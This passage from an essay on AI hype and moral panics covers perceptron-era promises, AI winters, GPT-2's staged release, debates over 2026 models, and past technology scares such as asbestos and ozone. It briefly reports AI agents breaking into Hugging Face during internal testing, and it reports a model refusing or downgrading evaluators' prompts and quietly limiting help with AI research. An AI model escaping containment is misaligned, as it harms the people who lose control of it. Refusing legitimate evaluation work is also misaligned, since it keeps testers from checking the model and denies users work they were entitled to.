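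The Economist's *Free exchange* extended his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. Together these figures imply that only about half of technologies enter the trough. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), by van Lente, Spitters and Peine, also found that hype patterns varied a lot across internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity.

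Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* already places generative AI past the peak of hype. This is a judgement about buyers' expectations, so we can infer little from it about how capable AI will become, and nothing about whether it is dangerous.

### AI's own booms and slumps

AI has gone through several rounds of promise and disappointment. In July 1958 the US Navy, which was funding the work, introduced reporters to the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed. In the demonstration, a computer took about 50 attempts to learn to tell cards marked on the left from those marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

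In its simplest form, the perceptron cannot be trained to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. If each input is 0 or 1, it outputs "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*. For it to output "yes" when either input is on alone, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. For it to output "no" when both inputs are off, *t* cannot be below zero. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

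Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a series of such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. These limits don't apply to networks with more layers, but nobody then had a good way to train them. American funders mostly backed symbolic AI instead, in which programmers write rules and logic by hand, and money for neural networks became scarce. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to this.

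The next famous disappointment came in Britain, where in 1973 the Science Research Council published a review of AI research it had commissioned from James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field. Researchers had promised machines that could translate languages and robots that could act sensibly in ordinary surroundings. Lighthill found that methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively. British funding shrank, and serious AI research continued at only a few universities.

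Many histories describe a first "AI winter" in the 1970s, a general collapse of money and interest. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an article for Communications of the ACM. He notes that membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. As TWiT summarised his argument, the laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon lost easy government money, and their members' complaints came to be treated as the history of the whole field. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so his figures don't rule out real cuts, but they make a general collapse hard to believe.

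The slump that began in the late 1980s is better established. Its cause was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Promoters said that companies could use it to capture the knowledge of their best staff. Japan started a national project to build intelligent computers, and the American military responded with a large programme of its own. Start-ups multiplied. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) covers several, including Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, AI researchers' favourite programming language.

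Some researchers foresaw trouble. *A History of AI* describes a session called "The Dark Ages of AI" at the field's leading conference in 1984, where Drew McDermott said that experienced researchers felt "deep unease" about expectations. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years the big strategic bets and all the start-ups had failed.

Much of this came true. Expert systems did useful work in narrow areas, but they failed on cases their developers had not foreseen, and keeping thousands of rules consistent was expensive. Ordinary computers became capable of running the same software for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. The American military cut its AI spending, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent machines it had promised. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the boom a government-funded bubble and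 says the real AI winter, a two-decade slump, began when it ended.

The slump in expert systems did damage beyond that market. *AI memories*, by an industry analyst, says the expert-systems business never grew very large but drew undue attention. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares that period with the present boom in language models and notes that a bust hurts research funding as well as commercial investment. Galanos's *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* reports that researchers in symbolic AI, who remembered the slump and were wary of another one, often criticised later talk of existential risk.

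Their caution was reasonable, because most warnings about AI depend on forecasts of what it will be able to do, and the field has a poor record with such forecasts. But some of the Navy's 1958 claims about the perceptron eventually came true, and machines that descend from it now see, talk and write. The claims were still hype, because the Navy had no good evidence for them at the time.

### Criti-hype

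In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. He argued that critics of technology, many of them fellow academics, accepted companies' inflated claims and turned them into warnings. They still predicted extraordinary change, in his view, and altered only whether it was good or bad. He called this "criti-hype".

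One of his targets was the belief that social media companies can control people's minds. Belshaw explains in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* that the writer Cory Doctorow has made a similar point about Meta. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that his company is extremely good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta has a mind-control ray is repeating his sales pitch.

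Applied to AI, the argument is that a machine could take over the world only if it were enormously capable. Warning that it might do so therefore also implies that it works, and investors and customers pay for things that work. Bender made this argument in 2023. LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay for describing work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". Meta was selling AI at the time, so people in the industry, as well as its critics, find the idea useful.

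Vinsel also worried that criti-hype displaces research on things that are hurting people now. In a 2024 follow-up, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complained that researchers who say they care about harm keep studying fashionable technologies that few people use yet.

There is some evidence that press coverage mixes praise for AI with fear of it. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) examined 55 education-related articles from The Globe and Mail and The Economist, published in the months around ChatGPT's release. Twenty-seven emphasized the overwhelming scope of its abilities, and 19 emphasized vulnerability, fear or existential risk. But two publications are a small sample, and the counts cannot show that the fear helped to sell anything.

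The argument also has gaps. Many products are dangerous because they work badly, such as a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, and warnings about those don't advertise anything. People may not want to buy power that frightens them. Most importantly, a true warning about a powerful machine also implies that the machine is powerful, so calling a warning criti-hype only counts against it if the claim of power is unsupported. Checking that requires examining particular systems.

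### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text for several paragraphs. It published a small version but withheld the full one, saying people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI presented this partly as an experiment in responsible release. Many news outlets ran headlines calling the model too dangerous to release, though OpenAI did not claim that it could threaten human survival.

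Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results. OpenAI had no product to sell, but it created a for-profit arm the following month, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The timing fits the suspicion that the warning was publicity, although nobody has shown that it led to the investment.

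OpenAI released larger versions in stages, so outsiders could test the concern. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by the model. The full version averaged 6.9 out of 10, barely above the 6.7 for a version half its size. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Both groups were working with OpenAI. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University independently built and released a model of similar size, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

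OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 could write plausible text, as claimed, but the evidence had not supported the claim that its release would cause serious harm. Fake text from much better models did become common a few years later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, in April 2026, Anthropic made a much stronger claim when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited the release, saying the model was "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting software flaws, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Anthropic said only the most skilled humans could do better. It said the model had found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser, and that 99 per cent of the flaws still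 had no fix.

Entrepreneur Loop's *Is Anthropic’s “Too Dangerous to Release” Claim Just Brilliant AI Safety Marketing* soon set out the critics' case that caution was a way of positioning a company worth $380 billion. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport accepted that language models had caused real security problems, but saw no evidence yet that Mythos had changed the situation much. Some early outside tests suggested to him that Mythos was the previous model, Opus 4.6, tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks. He also noted that Anthropic had leaked some of its source code a week earlier, and that researchers had immediately found serious flaws in it.

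The most useful outside evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that had early access to Mythos. It found that the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. Scientific American concluded that the danger was real, but "more bounded" than Anthropic had implied. That seems fair, because the result makes it very hard to argue that Anthropic made up the ability, but hacking tasks in a test are usually easier than breaking into a system whose owners are watching for intruders. The 73 per cent figure also doesn't settle Newport's objection by itself, since he was questioning how much Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6.

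Checking later models was harder. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, along with Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some testers withheld their private test questions because of Anthropic's new data retention rules. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also weakened the model's help with some AI research at first without telling users, and changed this after an outcry. Safeguards like these may well reduce the danger, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell how large it is.

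The intrusions Anthropic later admitted are good evidence that its models can do damage outside a test, but they became known too late to justify what the company said in April.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Vinsel's argument is compatible with rejecting both the industry's promises and its warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI normal but still expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and to change society over decades.

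In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the slow process by which people adopt those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital or bank then has to test it, change how its staff work and satisfy regulators. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness gives people time to notice and correct failures.

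They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They think a very capable system is dangerous mainly if people give it power without good controls, which companies have reasons not to do. They therefore favour resilience, such as better defences against hacking, over attempts to keep AI in a few hands. They regard catastrophe from a system with its own goals as speculative and think drastic measures against it could do harm.

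Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that people were already using AI for medical, legal and programming work without waiting for institutions to adapt, and that AI could speed up AI research inside a few companies even if adoption elsewhere was slow.

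In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it reached a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next few years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when, or whether, such systems will exist.

The events of 2026 challenge the essay further. If Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement, AI has begun to bypass slow adoption in the way Alexander and his colleagues described. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so they did harm before any hospital or bank could be cautious about adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of containment, and that better security is the kind of remedy they recommend. But their argument depends on a long delay between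 a new ability and its first serious harm, and in this case there was hardly any.

### A test for warnings

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or ability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Warnings need a slightly stricter standard, because a company may have support that nobody else can see. A warning is hype to the extent that it goes beyond the evidence available to outsiders.

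Applying this is easier if we separate what a system can do from what will happen as a result. Outsiders could read GPT-2's samples and try the small version, so the claim about its writing was well supported, but the claim about mass deception was mostly conjecture. The British results support much of what Anthropic said about Mythos's hacking ability. The claim about flaws in every major operating system and browser was harder to check in April, because publishing details of an unfixed flaw helps criminals, but it becomes easier to check as software makers issue fixes. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction goes much further beyond the public evidence. Outsiders can examine his reasons and the record of what agents have done, but they can't derive a particular number from either.

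A claim can fail this test and still be true, as some of the Navy's claims did. Insiders may also have good reasons for secrecy. But outsiders have to take a company's claims on trust unless the company gives independent testers access, or publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a finding now and the finding itself later, which proves that it had the finding at the time.

Reassurances have to meet the same standard as warnings. OpenAI's description of its agents' actions at RubyGems as "benign" does not meet it, given what outside researchers found there.

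## Moral panic and whether AI fear is one

Some critics call warnings about AI hype, and some also call the public's fear of AI a moral panic, meaning a sudden, widely shared and hostile fear out of proportion to the actual threat. People now use the term as a put-down in arguments about almost any risk, but it began as a sociological concept with fairly exact conditions, so one can check how well the alarm of autumn 2026 meets them.

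### Cohen's account

The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed the concept of moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He studied the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two British youth subcultures whose members had scuffled at seaside resorts in the early 1960s. The fights were minor, but newspapers and politicians treated them as a threat to the country. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) breaks Cohen's description of a typical panic into six stages.

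1. A condition, an event or a group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present it in stereotypes.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other "right-thinking people" take a moral stand against it.
4. Recognised experts offer diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities work out ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

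Cohen called the people at the centre of a panic "folk devils", because the public comes to see them as embodying a threat. Moral entrepreneurs are the individuals and groups who campaign to stamp out the behaviour. The police, courts and politicians then demand tougher measures in the name of public opinion. Cohen gave the largest role to journalists, who exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse to come and turned words such as "Mod" into symbols of menace. He thought this came from the normal practice of making news, not from a conspiracy. Members of the public he spoke to accepted the basic picture but doubted parts of it.

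The events of autumn 2026 roughly followed Cohen's stages. After the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, many retellings left out his and Hubinger's statement that current models are not an extinction threat. Politicians took sides, experts proposed remedies, and six companies signed an accord with no penalties. Cohen thought the laws that followed the panic over the Mods and Rockers were as much a ritual as a remedy, and a sceptic could say the same of the accord.

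But a sensible response to a real danger can follow the same order. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, journalists spread the warning, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals. Few people would call that a moral panic, because the danger justified the reaction.

### Five criteria

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed a checklist for moral panics instead of a sequence of stages. Its five criteria are concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. The threat may have some objective basis, so documented harm from AI does not rule out a moral panic about it.

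Concern means heightened worry about what some group is doing, and it can show up in opinion polls, news coverage and lobbying. Coverage and lobbying increased in September 2026. The polls are weaker evidence of concern, because liberals had become more worried about extinction but most measures of general opinion had hardly moved since 2023.

Hostility requires an enemy, and the AI alarm lacks an obvious one. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and so rejects any close comparison between panics and natural disasters. A machine that escapes control is more like a natural disaster than a folk devil, because nobody can shame or ostracise it. The leaders of AI companies are better candidates, because most Americans distrust them. But folk devils usually have little power to answer back, whereas these executives signed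 an accord with the president and issue many of the warnings themselves. Some of the autumn's fiercest hostility came from people who dismiss the danger, such as Trump, who wrote of a "SICK conspiracy".

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's consensus criterion requires only a minimum of agreement, across society or within some part of it, that the threat is real and serious. Americans widely agree that AI companies should meet independent safety standards, but they remain divided over the risk of extinction from AI.

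Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, argues that consensus has become rarer since Cohen's day because dissenting experts and the targets' defenders can now reach the public too. What starts as a moral panic may therefore turn into a culture war, in which rival groups fight over whose way of life deserves respect. The partisan divide over AI is still too shallow for a culture war, but the clash between Amodei and Trump already looks more like one than like the united front of bishops and editors that Cohen described. *Social media and moral panics* is more pessimistic about the same changes and argues that social media make people more prone to panic. Both could be right if alarms are now more frequent but people agree on them less easily.

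Volatility means that a panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides. The first British panic over mugging, which Stuart Hall and colleagues analysed in 1978, lasted 13 months. Attention to AI jumped just as suddenly in September 2026 and may drop as fast. The Pew series shows that underlying worry has lasted far longer.

Garland thinks the checklist leaves out two things that mattered to Cohen: moral soul-searching and a belief that the trouble is a symptom of something deeper. Both are easy to find in the AI debate. Many Americans fear, for example, that people will become unable to make their own decisions without AI, which is as much a worry about people as about machines. But Garland also repeats the criminologist Paul Rock's criticism that analysts of panics seldom show that such background anxieties caused the outcry. No poll shows that these anxieties cause the fear of extinction from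 AI.

The remaining criterion is disproportion, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda treat as the basis of the whole concept. Applying it to AI requires knowing how large the danger is, and the two sides disagree about that. Critics have tried to avoid this problem by comparing AI with earlier technologies that frightened people, or by looking at who is spreading the fear.

### Panics that repeat

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) found that fears about social media and smartphones closely resembled fears about radio in the 1940s. She named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill for ever, and divided it into four stages.

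The cycle begins with panic creation. A new technology takes up more of people's time, especially children's, and adults link it to a problem they already worry about, such as teenage violence. Many assume that the technology affects everyone in the same way and that nobody can steer it. Orben cites a study in which 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped.

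The next step is political outsourcing, in which politicians leave the search for a solution to scientists, who receive money and prestige for taking it on. Politicians gain from standing up for children against an industry, and blaming a device is easier than dealing with inequality or poor health care. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning to her fellow psychologists that they risk becoming an "accomplice" to the cycle.

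Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers start from a practical worry and have no shared theory of how technologies affect people, so they can't use what they learned about radio to predict the effects of television. They first treat the new technology as a single thing and its users as all alike, and look for one harm that it causes. Later they examine different users and different content, and consider whether cause and effect run both ways. Time online might make children unhappy, for instance, but unhappy children might also spend more time online. When another technology arrives, researchers return to the crude questions they started with.

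In the final stage, policymakers still lack the evidence they need, and a new panic begins. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time people can see a technology's unwanted effects, they depend on it too much to control it easily. She suggests that policy on new technologies may always have to be something of a gamble.

Orben's account fits worries about children and chatbots well, but it fits existential risk badly, because nobody can study the effects of a system that does not exist, as researchers could with the radio and the smartphone. She also does not claim that the old fears were false. In her account, evidence did not calm the public, who moved on to the next technology, so a fear can fade without anyone having refuted it. Collingridge's argument is, if anything, a reason to act early.

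Grady and Castro (2023) drew a more confident lesson in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes innovation and is wary of regulation. Their "tech panic cycle" also has four stages. In "trusting beginnings", few people know the technology, and alarmists imagine harms. In "rising panic", threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread the fear until it reaches a "height of hysteria". In the third stage, fears deflate as people use the technology and come to like it. In the fourth, society moves on, and the alarmists find something new to fear. In May 2023 Grady and Castro put generative AI in the "rising panic" stage and urged policymakers to hold off on new rules aimed at it.

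Grady and Castro illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded sound and film, all of which society came to accept. Asbestos and leaded petrol would produce a different curve, because fears about them were justified. Fear also achieved something in the history they describe, when American musicians in the 1940s refused to make records until they were granted royalties. Grady and Castro add that many alarmists exaggerate because alarm attracts funding, but the same suspicion applies equally to people who profit from calm.

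If they are right, fear should decline as people get used to AI. Psychology offers some support for this. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience of a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. But Americans were as worried about AI in 2026 as in August 2023, although far more of them had used it by 2026, and in April 2023 frequent users were more concerned about extinction than others were. A defender of the cycle could answer that fear of novels took most of a century to fade. That may be true, but almost any poll result is compatible with a cycle that has no fixed length.

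*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* is more cautious and suggests only that some present concerns about AI may subside as earlier privacy scares did, including one over the first portable cameras. Even in that case, it matters whether people stopped objecting because they found the cameras harmless or because they gave up on a kind of privacy they could no longer protect.

### An inverted panic?

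Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix look instead at who spreads the fear. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes a backlash that had become physical by the autumn. Authorities in San Francisco, New York State and Thailand had halted data centre construction. Activists in Amsterdam threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction, and vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Protesters' posters showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix think it is often unclear which technology the protesters oppose.

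They blame this partly on the word "AI", which may refer to a method, a model, an application, a network of data centres or a fictional machine. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things people call AI may not share a common nature. Yet the word suggests intelligence and sophistication, so people can switch between its meanings and keep the same prestige.

One of their examples comes from Huang, who said in a 2026 interview that people would use much more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate science are mostly small predictive models, while companies are building data centres for large language models, which need far more energy and have done little for the climate. Calling both "AI" allows people to justify the energy used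 by large language models by pointing to the possible climate benefits of the smaller ones.

Luccioni and LaCroix mainly argue that the AI panic reverses Cohen's model. Cohen's moral entrepreneurs campaigned against other people's behaviour, whereas the loudest warnings about AI come from the chief executives, scientists and investors of the companies that make it. The folk devil has also changed, from a marginal group of people to an imaginary, all-powerful machine. Luccioni and LaCroix believe this benefits the companies by advertising their products and drawing attention away from energy use, working conditions and copyright. Protesters who attack AI as a single, unstoppable force unintentionally reinforce the companies' story.

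They also argue that fear helps companies avoid responsibility. If AI is unlike anything before it, ordinary law may not seem to apply. After the Hugging Face attack, they say, talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk. They want people to name the particular tool they are discussing, and courts to apply existing negligence and consumer protection law. They also want legislators to write narrow laws for specific uses, and companies to disclose how much energy and labour their systems use.

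The point about responsibility is good, because makers can be negligent even when their agents surprise them. But the vagueness of "AI" explains the posters better than it explains the warnings, since Coxon and Hubinger said which systems they feared.

People have stirred up fear of their own product before. Garland mentions record producers who tried to provoke a panic about ecstasy at acid house raves because they wanted the publicity. Goode and Ben-Yehuda called panics of this general kind "elite-engineered", meaning that an elite spreads fears it knows to be exaggerated to distract people from problems it cannot or will not solve. According to Critcher, they thought elites played a marginal role in most panics and gave more weight to popular anxiety and middle-class campaigners. Showing that the AI alarm is an exception would require evidence that executives do not believe what they say.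 Coxon's testimony that executives sound calmer in public than in private is evidence that they do believe it.

The biggest problem for the inverted account is that people with no stake in the AI companies also fear AI, so the companies cannot have invented the fear. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building the systems they promise, which would be a strange aim for anyone trying to promote those systems. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention thousands of researchers and policymakers who signed open letters calling for a pause or a halt. Such people may have other motives, including status, but most would gain nothing from a higher share price.

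They may still have amplified it. Hubinger's estimate became news largely because he works at Anthropic, and a professor who gave the same number would have drawn less attention. This weaker version of the argument is plausible, but it explains only why so many people heard the warning. Whether they were right to be alarmed depends on how great the danger is, which Luccioni and LaCroix don't estimate. They call many of the public's anxieties "genuine and justified" and existential risk "inflated", so the panic they have in mind must mainly concern existential risk, which nobody has been able to measure.

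### Out of proportion to what?

Whether public fear of AI is a panic depends on how large the danger is. The expected number of deaths is the probability *p* that AI kills everyone in the next decade, multiplied by the roughly 8 billion people alive. If *p* is 10 per cent, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, the expected number is 800 million, and a voluntary accord looks like a feeble response. If *p* is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, and the alarm of September looks excessive. The public's reaction is the same in both cases, so calling it a panic assumes that *p* is small and calling it measured assumes that *p* is large, when the size of *p* is the point in dispute.

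*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), for example, describes fears of human extinction as "clearly exaggerated" but gives no estimate of the risk. A table in the article also lists facial recognition that misidentifies people because of their race among the concerns of a moral panic. This stretches the term, because that harm is well documented. It apparently counts as panic because the speaker names a problem without offering a solution.

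Critics of the concept made this objection long before anyone applied the term to AI. Some said that analysts who find a reaction disproportionate are only comparing it with their own picture of reality. Garland adds that "moral panic" is almost always an outsider's label, and that sociologists seldom apply it to moral concerns they share. He still keeps the concept, and thinks researchers can often establish how common a behaviour is, how much damage it does and even how risky it is, though people will always differ over how much moral weight it deserves.

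His best example is the historian Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to write a book debunking fears about child pornography on the internet, but concluded from the evidence that the problem was real and neglected. So an investigation can overturn an analyst's first judgement. The probability of human extinction from AI is also a factual matter, but it is harder to investigate because there are no past cases to count.

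Goode defends the concept more combatively, using the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. He points out that his critics contradict themselves when they say that nobody can compare concern with harm, and then say that the concern about LSD was proportionate to its harm. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it does not answer someone who says only that the size of the danger from AI is unknown.

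He also compares LSD with alcohol, which did at least as much harm at the time but caused much less outrage. Such a comparison can show that outrage is out of proportion to harm without an absolute scale, if both harms have a record. One could use it to ask whether newspapers give deepfakes too much space compared with ordinary fraud. It does not work for extinction, which has no record.

Goode lists several clues that a panic may be under way. People repeat atrocity stories that turn out to be false, present rare outcomes as typical and use words such as "plague" and "unprecedented". Campaigners attach their own causes to the scare, and politicians propose suspending constitutional rights. Heated language was common in the autumn of 2026, but it is weak evidence of panic, because a claim that AI "could kill us all" would sound heated even if it were true. The accord did not suspend anyone's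 rights. False stories are the most useful clue, because anyone can check them without knowing how large the danger is.

Disproportion is easiest to show when people have made up a fact or a figure. American campaigners in the 1980s claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year, until journalists began to attack the numbers. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a paper reporting that LSD damages chromosomes, and a detailed refutation in 1971 received far less coverage.

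Some criticism of AI has likewise relied on inaccurate claims. Grady and Castro report that the campaign group Access Now accused Microsoft of training a speech model, Vall-E, by secretly listening to people's Teams calls, when the company had used a public collection of recordings. Luccioni and LaCroix note that the same inaccurate figures for AI's environmental impact keep circulating because reliable ones are scarce. People who dismiss the danger also spread unsupported claims, such as the story that Coxon was a Democratic operative.

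Even so, a false claim does not make the whole fear excessive. Garland contrasts the scare over satanic ritual abuse, which seems to have rested entirely on unsubstantiated claims, with ordinary child abuse, which was real and would have required action even without hysteria. Both alarmed the public in the same period, and investigators had to separate them case by case. Likewise, a wrong figure for a chatbot's water use needs correcting, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI can contain its agents.

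## What past technology scares show

There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so people who doubt the danger often argue from the history of other technologies. At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said she was not worried about existential risk because people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world.

1. People feared earlier technologies.
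2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. AI is another such technology.
4. So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

The argument's conclusion is only that the fear is probably wrong. It appeals to people partly because they don't have to estimate the danger directly.

The first premise is mostly true. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, lists fears going back to Socrates, who thought writing would weaken people's memories. Scribes in Genoa petitioned against the printing press in 1474, and Victorians worried that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad. But an old clipping shows at most that one writer was afraid. Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017) includes a New York Times line that calls Furby, a talking toy, "a threat to nothing but the wallets and emotional equilibrium of desperately shopping parents", but the line is a joke about shopping. There is also little evidence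 that any respected figure expected trains or electricity to end the world. People feared for their nerves and their jobs, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires because the wires were killing people.

### Two false alarms

In 1954 the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued in *Seduction of the Innocent* that crime and horror comics helped turn children into delinquents. Many of the troubled children he treated read comics, but so did most other American children, and nobody has shown that comics caused a rise in crime. A Senate subcommittee held hearings that spring, and publishers soon adopted a code that banned vampires and sympathetic criminals. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley compared the book with Wertham's notes and found that he had altered children's accounts and merged several children into one.

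The alarm over the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, is closer to the fear of AI because it concerned the end of the world. In 2008 two men sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider from starting, saying it might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, had been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years with more energy than the collider's. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, very dense stars would have trapped them and been destroyed, but astronomers can see old stars of this kind. The court dismissed the case without ruling on the physics. The collider has run at high energy since 2010 and has produced no black holes.

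The alarms over comic books and the particle collider were both false, and the evidence for them was weak even at the time. Fredric Wertham's research on comics had no proper comparison group, and nearly all the specialists rejected the case against the collider. Cosmic rays had also long produced similar collisions without harm. Nobody can offer the same reassurance about superintelligence, because it has no natural precedent and the specialists disagree.

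### Three warnings that came true

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes how slowly the authorities responded. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor from a workroom of ten. Nobody checked the story, and the inquiry did not include asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British study in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain introduced dust controls the following year, but the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. Researchers at the time expected past exposure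 to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in western Europe over the next 35 years.

The warnings about leaded petrol also came early. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead from car exhausts would be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who developed the additive, replied that the company had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that about a dozen workers who made the additive had died by 1925, some after hallucinating. That year the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

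He was right, but governments took at least another 45 years to begin phasing out leaded gasoline. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* dates its disappearance from the American market to 1986 and the end of the European phase-out to 2000. Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly as lead in the air declined.

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They based their warning on chemistry, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays within about four years, and in 1979 the European Community agreed to limit production, according to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues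 at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFCs.

Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the good outcome on ozone more to luck than to judgement. Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations Environment Programme estimate that action since 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

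These cases refute the second premise if it means that all such fears proved wrong. Asbestos and lead were already injuring workers when the warnings came, so they most resemble AI's present harms. The ozone warning is more like a warning of existential risk, because it was a forecast of worldwide damage that nobody had yet seen. But researchers cannot yet test a superintelligent system the way chemists could test the individual reactions behind ozone loss in a laboratory.

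### The Y2K bug

In a third kind of case, people still dispute whether the alarm was false. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, hospitals and power grids could fail on 1 January 2000. Gartner, the firm behind the hype cycle, estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The United States and Russia worked together to prevent a glitch in an early-warning system from setting off a nuclear launch.

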